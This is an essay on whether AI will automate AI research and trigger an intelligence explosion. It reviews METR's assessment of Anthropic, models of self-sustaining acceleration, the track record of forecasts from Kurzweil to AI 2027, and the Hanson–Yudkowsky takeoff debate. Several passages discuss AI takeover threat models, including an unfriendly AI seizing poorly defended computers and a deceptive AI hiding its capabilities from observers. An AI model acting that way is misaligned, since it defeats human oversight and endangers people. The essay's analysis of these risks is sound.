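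The factor of two matters because Anthropic would reach a threshold in its safety policy if progress ran at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI was a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

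Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Capabilities grow through better software and through more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and training compute keeps to its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
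2. Better software needs both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of the software's, or four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the researchers need a further boost just to hold the new pace. That brings the figure to perhaps ten.

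Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter was only 2.5-fold, and it covered only coding agents. Either AI became several times more useful within months, or it accounts for less of the acceleration than METR guesses, or researchers' time matters more to progress than Cotra assumes. The redacted evidence may help settle this, but the public evidence does not.

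### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

METR measured Anthropic's progress while the company was also adding staff and chips, so a doubled pace does not show that the loop could keep accelerating without them. Cunningham and colleagues addressed that question in September 2026, two months before METR's assessment. They multiply three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

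return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. To estimate the last number, they compared models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the computing power used to train them. Scores rose by about 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase in computing power. If algorithmic efficiency helps as much as computing power does, doubling that efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

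The only number still missing is the middle one, the effect of one more index point on research productivity. The other two are 1 and 6.5, and the product of all three has to exceed 1, so one more point must raise research productivity by at least about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

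To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the fourfold gain reported by staff is taken at face value and spread evenly over those 16 points, it comes to about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying the three numbers then gives about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

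They regard fourfold as very likely too high, so the true average was probably lower still. But the gain per point could have risen steeply over the period. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole gain, the recent figure would be twice the average and above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

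Cotra's tenfold speed-up does not overturn the calculation, because it applies only to researchers. They supply half of research effort in Cotra's model, so total effort rises by the square root of ten, or 3.2-fold. This is less than the increase used by Cunningham and colleagues, who generously applied the whole fourfold gain to research effort.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it falls short by less than a factor of two. Changing a few inputs to their formula can produce a gap as large as Naam's or no gap at all.

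| Assumptions | Gain in research effort per index point | Product (above 1 is self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort rose fourfold over 16 points | 9% | 0.56 |
| Researchers became four times as fast, and research effort rose by that factor to the power 0.55 | 5% | 0.31 |
| The same, but researchers became only twice as fast | 2.4% | 0.15 |
| Research effort rose fourfold, and algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 1.2 |

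The third row uses the upper end of what technical workers told METR about the value of their work. The loop would then have to be six or seven times stronger to sustain itself, which is within Naam's range. The last row uses a 2026 estimate of progress across all the software that goes into a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite this estimate but do not adopt it. With that estimate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the loop already sustains itself. Published estimates of algorithmic progress therefore differ enough to change the conclusion about whether the loop sustains itself.

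Spending gives another way to estimate the gain per point. Older data suggest that a model one index point more capable is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the weaker model. If companies spend efficiently, the effect of those copies on research depends on the share of the research budget that goes on running AI. If that share is a tenth, one point raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent, and the loop falls short by a factor of 5 to 10, the same as Naam's estimate. To reach 15 per cent, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI.

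These calculations all assume that better algorithms can substitute for more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Models would then stop improving until more chips arrived, no matter how many discoveries automated researchers made.

### The data that would settle it

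The companies have most of the missing numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues asked them to publish three kinds. The training compute of models released since 2024 would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and whether the last row of the table is realistic. A breakdown of research spending into people, experiments, data and running AI would help measure the return to research precisely and test the estimate from spending. Direct measures of what models contribute, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced, would reduce reliance on surveys and counts of code.

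Companies have published partial data of the second kind. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days at that rate. Outsiders can't convert this to a share of the budget without knowing the company's total research spending per person. List prices also probably overstate what the AI costs OpenAI to run.

The gain per index point matters most and has the least evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial to measure the effect of extra capability. A company could give a new model to some randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others, then compare how much progress the teams make with the same staff and chips. Because the index measures the difference between the two models, the result could be converted directly into a percentage gain per point. Repeating the trial with each new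 model would show whether the percentage is approaching 15.

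## Dated forecasts and how they have fared

Forecasters have to date an intelligence explosion from indirect evidence. Kurzweil bases his dates on trends in computing, while Yudkowsky's institute long declined to name a year. More recent forecasters, many of whom share Yudkowsky's worries, model how AI takes over AI research and how much that speeds up the research.

The oldest forecasts were wrong. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 and Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast that exponential growth would bring computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Moravec reasoned from hardware much as Kurzweil does, so a smooth trend in computing does not guarantee an accurate date for AI.

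### Kurzweil's scores for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil at least wrote down predictions that people could check. Yudkowsky complained in *Disappointment in the Future* (2008) that futurism is sold as entertainment, and that television stations never show what a pundit predicted three years earlier. He also thought Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were not looking good.

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the same book's predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them from true to false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, graded the statements more harshly. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions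 for 2019 in the same way.

| Predictions for | Graders | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2%, with another 12% partially correct |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | about 24% | about 65% |

Kurzweil's score for his own predictions is 44 percentage points higher than the nine volunteers' score. Part of the gap comes from how he treats late predictions. He says he made his predictions for decades, not single years, so he counts one as essentially correct if it was only a few years away from coming true. This accounts for just 12 predictions, or 8 of the 44 points.

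The wording of the predictions probably explains more of the difference between Kurzweil's ratings and the volunteers'. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as correct because people carry phones in their shirt pockets and wear music players as pins. He also predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he defends this by counting cameras and MP3 players as computers. A volunteer who takes "computer" or "embedded" in the ordinary sense will mark both predictions as false. Some volunteers may also not have known about products that existed.

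The results also depend on how graders divide the text into predictions. Several of the predictions for 2019 depended on convincing virtual reality, including one that a fully convincing sense of touch would be widely available. Virtual reality that good didn't arrive, so they failed together. The graders agreed unanimously on only five predictions, all of which they called false, and most of those five depended on virtual reality. A hundred predictions therefore amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests. A prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's theory. Kurzweil's prediction that most meetings would be remote was false in 2019 and true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

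None of these scores measures skill very well, since nobody knows how another forecaster in 1999 would have done on the same list. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That judgement seems fair for the 2009 predictions. The 2019 predictions did worse, but one reader of Armstrong's results noticed in 2020 that the errors were mostly about hardware and biology. Kurzweil had done much better on software such as speech recognition and machine translation, some of which had only just become good enough to meet his predictions. This pattern is more relevant to his forecast for AI than the overall percentage is.

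### The 2029 forecast and the bet with Kapor

In September 2026 the Hungarian site ma.hu reported that Kurzweil still expected human-level AI around 2029, a date he first gave in 1999. Most people in the field thought that was very early at the time, but by late 2026 several well-known forecasters expected human-level AI sooner than he did.

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would have passed the Turing test by 2029. The bet is still open. According to *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

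Machines have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) describes a study published in May 2026, in which judges talked to a person and a machine and had to say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular personality, the judges chose it as the person 73 per cent of the time. Those conversations lasted minutes. Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), three judges each question the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer has to fool at least two of the judges. In two hours, a judge has far more chances to find something the machine can't do.

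When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil did not claim a win. He published a transcript of his own conversation with it to show how weak it was. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85 per cent chance of yes on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), so they thought Kurzweil would probably win.

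A win would support Kurzweil's date more than his method, since today's language models did not come from the brain research he counted on.

### Expert opinion in 2009 and 2025

In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over machines, but some members wanted researchers to define an explosion better and work out how likely one was.

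For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

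But in 16 of the interviews, people expressed doubts about explosive growth. Computing power was the limit mentioned most often, in 11 interviews, followed by data, in 5. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong, and sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being called crackpots.

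The sharp contrast with the AAAI panel doesn't measure how far opinion has moved. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. They found some of these people by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts. They also defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that eventually needs no human help, a weaker definition than the growth to infinity that some economists mean. The interviews took place before most of the evidence from 2026 appeared, so opinion may have shifted again.

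Experts' forecasts may still have some value. An often-cited study, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), found no difference between the dates AI experts and non-experts gave for AI. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario built on the automation of AI research, came out in April 2025. It described how AI might fully automate coding and then reach superintelligence within 2027. Readers often took this as a prediction for 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can give one year a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably happen after it.

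Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's first year. Most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule, but its numerical measures had moved at only about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's figure. The check also exposed an error in the curve published with *AI 2027* for METR's coding time horizon. The time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but its actual growth almost exactly matched a central run of the model.

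At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 become about 32, so the events forecast for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, which would move those events to between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

The forecasters' own dates have moved both later and earlier. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming, was late 2029. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median had moved to mid-2028. One reason was that METR's time horizon was doubling faster than the three had thought. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut his estimate of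 the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That cut, which rests on one person's judgement, by itself brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore looked for a method that didn't depend on choosing a time horizon. They estimate how many times faster AI makes software engineers, subtract one, and extrapolate from how quickly the result doubles. Suppose that AI makes engineers 3 times as fast, that full automation corresponds to 17 times, and that the extra speed doubles every six months. The extra speed then has to grow from 2 to 16, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. If full automation corresponds to 33 times instead, the date is only six months later. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it affects every doubling.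 In August this approach left their dates almost unchanged.

Three months later the dates changed a great deal. Lifland's group inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put AI's contribution about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. *AI 2027* had predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures in 2025, but it now looked too slow on the measure that matters most for Good's loop.

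Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI that a company would prefer, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A straight-line extrapolation of research judgement gives July or September 2027, and the growth in staff's reported productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Several of the methods start from data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If METR's estimate is too high, those methods will all be wrong.

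### The forecasts of late 2026

Other forecasters reacted to the same news, but they were often dating different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six kinds of date that people confuse, from the arrival of a particular capability to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. The table gives the event that each forecast dates.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Evidence that did or didn't move the forecast |
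|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland, Kokotajlo and others) | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | METR's report, above all |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | METR's report, above all |
| Paul Christiano | Possible takeover by AI | Within 6 to 12 months | The pace of progress, after METR's report |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, perhaps in 2027 | AI's results in mathematics |
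| Daniel Kokotajlo | Explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | How close AI research seems to full automation |
| Ege Erdil | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 | Not persuaded that software can accelerate on fixed computing power |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Companies' earlier reports; METR added little |
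| LEAP expert panel | AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical tasks | Median of 2050 | Surveyed in April and May, before METR's report |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was describing a risk if development continues on its current course, so his entry is not a median date for takeover.

Earlier in 2026, superintelligence seemed most of a decade away to Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI. Patel changed position in about three months, and explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI's progress in mathematics was the reason. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord had objected that AI systems prove theorems but show little sign of asking profound questions.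 Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and don't much care about theory.

The comparison has a weakness, since a computer can check a proof but not whether a model has become more useful. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that researchers do have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. Patel also cites a study made with a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the data gains came from filtering and from generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This answer is reasonable for the first stage but weaker for the later stages, where Lambert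 locates most of the difficulty.

Kokotajlo and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, come closest to disagreeing directly, because they gave odds on the same event. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil traces the difference to whether better AI can keep speeding up research with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. He puts the chance of this at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, and his median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects present limits, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly once AI does all the research. Published estimates of how well computing power and thinking can substitute for each other are too uncertain to show who is right. Part of Erdil's outlook can soon be tested, because he also named things he expects by the end of 2027, including AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and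 robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Differences in definition cannot explain why the LEAP panel's forecast is so far from the rest. The panel of experts and skilled forecasters, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, considered an event that is in some ways easier to reach than the AI Futures Project's, since it covers 90 per cent of tasks instead of virtually all. However, it also limits the cost to five times that of a human. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, praises the panel for defining its event at all. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining it, which will make the prediction hard to grade.

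Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, when the companies published their own figures, and that some are now overreacting. The warning about overreaction is fair, because a forecast that moves by a year or more after a single report can move back just as quickly.

### Direction and speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates the claims that AI will automate AI research, that this will lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world. Each claim has a part about direction and a part about speed and scale, a distinction that is useful for interpreting these records. Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their best arguments count only against the parts about speed and scale.

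Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting cheaper and that machines would learn to handle language, but he often expected people to put them to new uses sooner than they did. *AI 2027* was right about coding agents, but most of its numerical forecasts for 2025 assumed faster progress than occurred. Sceptical forecasters have underestimated the pace. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Williams notes that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

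These records are a good reason not to dismiss people who expect AI to take over AI research. They are much weaker evidence for an explosion, because an explosion is a claim about speed. AI could automate research and go on to surpass people at everything through steady progress, without an explosion. Good's own forecast was right about the direction but wrong about the timing, since machines did begin to help design better machines, but a quarter of a century after his deadline.

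## Whether one project could pull ahead of the world: Hanson and Yudkowsky

An intelligence explosion could be local, inside one project, or global, across the whole economy, and even a correct date for it would not show which. If one project pulls far ahead, the future depends largely on the goals of one machine, or of the people who control it. A single machine with bad goals matters much less if thousands of companies advance together, because laws, markets and rival machines can restrain it.

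Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether one project could pull ahead of the world. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson put the chance that a single AI would go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent.

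### A designer that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky started from what he called optimization power, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Shuffling the parts of a car at random would almost never produce something that drives, so whatever produces cars must have a lot of this power. Natural selection and human thought both have it, but in each case the process doing the designing hardly changes. The cats that natural selection produced did not change how it works. People invented writing and science, which help them think, but they still have much the same brains as the first farmers.

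An AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would remove this constant brain from the loop. Suppose its programmers give it an ordinary-looking programming problem, such as finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. The AI uses such a method itself, so solving the problem makes it better at solving the next one.

Yudkowsky expected progress to come in jumps. One development can set off a cascade of others, as when farming led to trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. A single insight, such as calculus, can make many problems easy at once. A growing AI might also find a large stock of resources ready to take, such as poorly defended computers on the Internet.

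Yudkowsky knew that a self-improving program can stop improving. An optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can also work on its own code. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, it has time to find a few more improvements, but the total gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and never passes 25. Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb and even the rules it used for revising them. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before, but then it stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search.

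### Growth that spreads

Hanson expected fast change too. He described history as long periods of steady growth, broken by rare jumps to faster growth that came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From this pattern he guessed that another jump was likely within a century and would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month.

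Hanson objected to the idea that one small group would keep the gains. Today's form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. Hanson attributed the smaller gaps mainly to leaks of information, since neighbours could see what worked and copy it. He added that the gap between competitors widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, and narrows when firms share standards or buy their inputs from one another.

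To test the opposite view, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that help improve each other. It asks investors for millions to fund a burst of mutual improvement, and it plans to keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

### Engelbart's mouse

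Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for people who build computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They had an enormous head start on what Hanson considered the most powerful invention of the century, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

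Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse isn't recursive enough. It might make a researcher 10 per cent better at some problems, but it doesn't design better mice. He added that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Hanson found the 10 per cent hard to believe, even for making better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, when so many inventions make further inventions easier. Yudkowsky answered that the part of the gain that matters is the part that goes back into making better tools, and he doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

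Engelbart's case shows that a feedback loop between tools is not enough for dominance. It is a weak test of whether a machine that does the thinking itself could dominate, because people did nearly all the thinking in Engelbart's laboratory. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research, which would put Claude somewhere between the two cases.

### What history can test

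Hanson also tried to derive predictions from Yudkowsky's account. If changes to the process that does the designing matter most, the biggest accelerations in history should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next biggest with cells, sex, writing and science. Of five dramatic events in the early fossil record, Hanson thought perhaps two fitted the second group and none fitted the first. He thought it implausible that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote hardly helped farmers.

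Yudkowsky said he had never meant to predict growth rates. A better design need not produce growth. If a new kind of wolf uses 10 per cent more energy to hunt 20 per cent better, and the supply of rabbits is fixed, there may eventually be fewer wolves.

Hanson then asked what evidence supported Yudkowsky's concepts if the historical record could not. Yudkowsky replied that rough claims need less support than precise ones. He was confident that much faster engineers would make faster progress, but he would not name a doubling time. He objected to Hanson's growth modes much as he did to Kurzweil's curves, saying that they described a pattern without identifying its cause, and that the pattern might not continue once progress no longer depended on human brains. Hanson himself saw a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

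Hanson had the stronger argument about method, because fossils cannot support a theory that would fit any fossil record. Yudkowsky was right that one cannot infer from a trend what happens when its cause changes. But his example of the fast engineers is about speed, and two rival projects could both have such engineers, so it does not show that one project would pull ahead.

### Architecture against content

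The dispute about location depended on whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees, though close relatives of humans, got nothing from the human takeoff. Hanson attributed this to the species boundary, which blocks the transfer of useful genes. Among humans, innovations spread by imitation and conversation, so he asked what barrier would stop them from spreading among AIs.

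Yudkowsky answered that AIs of different designs would not understand each other's thoughts. If two of them saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it, in effect in a private language. An AI could modify its own code far more easily than it could sell the modification to an AI with different code, and biological humans could not install such improvements at all. The gains, and the further gains built on them, would therefore stay with the AI that made them.

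Hanson replied that almost every technology starts in many incompatible styles and then converges. Researchers with grand visions like to start from scratch, but commercial developers try much harder to match standards. Groups that share improvements usually beat those that work alone.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement stemmed from different views of what intelligence is made of. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that architecture was overrated and that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this reasoning plausible. Lenat went on to lead Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, but Yudkowsky called nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. He argued that Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, while Cyc would be left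 with a little logic and arithmetic. Hanson objected that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

Hanson later compared minds to cities in a 2010 post included in his book with Yudkowsky. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organized the city, and nobody fully understands why it works. Hanson saw no prospect of a deep theory that would suddenly make one city vastly better than the rest. Cities improve as people get many details right, and he expected minds to improve the same way.

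### Races and warning

Hanson warned that people can frame any big new technology as a total war, and that careless talk of such a war could start one. Yudkowsky replied that an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead would take everything instead of trading. He distinguished three cases. Progress may be smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even without sharing. It may be steep enough that sharing decides whether anyone does. Or it may contain cliffs, where one discovery lets its owner take over, however much everyone had shared before. Expectations can be self-fulfilling only in the steep case. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably steep, but that AI had cliffs. Hanson answered that anything can look winner-take-all to people who expect others to see it that way. He had not yet seen the very good further argument Yudkowsky would need to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than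 any earlier technology.

In a scenario by the economist James Miller, some firms would build the first human-level machine even at a large loss, for the prestige. A group with $300 million could rent spare computing power instead of buying it, and so use about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. The first machine would therefore arrive years before cheap ones, giving everyone warning that cheap ones were coming. Miller expected governments to respond by spending trillions. The United States and China might both prefer that everyone slow down to make the machines friendly, but each would do better by taking chances. Hanson commented that Miller was assuming people would behave as if in a total war, and that there need not be a race to win.

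Miller's scenario makes a surprise takeover by an obscure project less likely, because an expensive first machine is hard to overlook. It also shows how governments could start a race because they expect a cliff, even if there isn't one.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson remained unpersuaded. He responded to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 with a post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom", and when Yudkowsky claimed in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero was relevant to their debate, Hanson asked what it showed about the complexity of a general AI. He still measures AI mainly by the share of jobs it can do more cheaply than people, and he doesn't think it crazy to expect humans to be better at some jobs in 2100. He also holds that the spread of innovations has usually mattered more to growth than their invention. This describes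 human economies well, but an AI running as many copies in one company's data centres could spread an innovation among them almost at once, without sharing it with anyone else.

### Christiano's gradualism

Hanson had expected emulated human brains to arrive before other human-level AI, but machine learning advanced faster than brain emulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano took over as the leading gradualist with a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows by 2.8 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19 per cent a year, so people would notice something extraordinary happening. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about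 one in three.

His main reason is that before anyone can build an impressive thing, someone can usually build a slightly worse version that is already useful. AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. This also makes a runaway project less likely, because the leader's rivals would already have the mediocre version.

Yudkowsky replied that smooth progress on one measure can look sudden on the measures people care about. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but the later jump from 66 to 200 changes everything. Regulators may also keep useful AI off the market, and a deceptive AI may hide what it can do, so economic figures could stay flat until very late.

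They also returned to the chimpanzees. Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could make an enormous difference. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should miss fewer such gains. Yudkowsky agreed that this should change the curve somewhat, but not that it made gradual progress the obvious forecast. He went back to the chain reaction, where a tiny change in the multiplication factor determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away.

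Christiano's point about usefulness is strong, and the years since have mostly supported it. AI that helped programmers a little came before AI that helped them a lot, and several companies sold both. His test in terms of world output looks weaker. In 2026 Christiano warned that an AI takeover was possible within a year. If that happened, it would come without the years of very fast economic growth that were supposed to give people time to prepare.

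Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to find one question to bet on, whether an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought it slightly more likely. AI has since reached gold-medal standard, but this result bears on the pace of progress and hardly at all on how far one project can get ahead.

### What deep learning did to each side

Neither man foresaw the kind of AI that arrived. The table compares their expectations in 2008 with what followed.

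| Question | Hanson in 2008 | Yudkowsky in 2008 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI needs most | A great deal of content | The right architecture and insight into intelligence | Large general networks, vast amounts of data and computing power |
| Narrow or general systems | Gradual improvement of many parts | One general mind | General models that do many kinds of work |
| What drives progress up to the human level | A large community that shares improvements | Programmers at first, then the AI itself | Mostly human researchers, with growing help from AI |
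| Who leads | Many firms advancing together | Possibly one project, far ahead | A few large companies, close together |

Hanson said that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of humanity's accumulated content. He was right that content mattered, and language models inherit it by training on human text. But he was wrong about how machines would get it. In the same exchange he called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and language models come close to doing that without anyone having entered their common sense by hand.

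Yudkowsky was right that general systems would be the ones able to do difficult jobs. He had argued that a machine as good as a human at biological research would need a whole mind behind it, which could also learn many other jobs. He was wrong about how such systems would be built. Asked whether he used neural networks, he answered "emphatically not", and he ridiculed the plan to run them on a supercomputer as powerful as a brain as a way to avoid understanding intelligence. Developers have since made great progress without that understanding.

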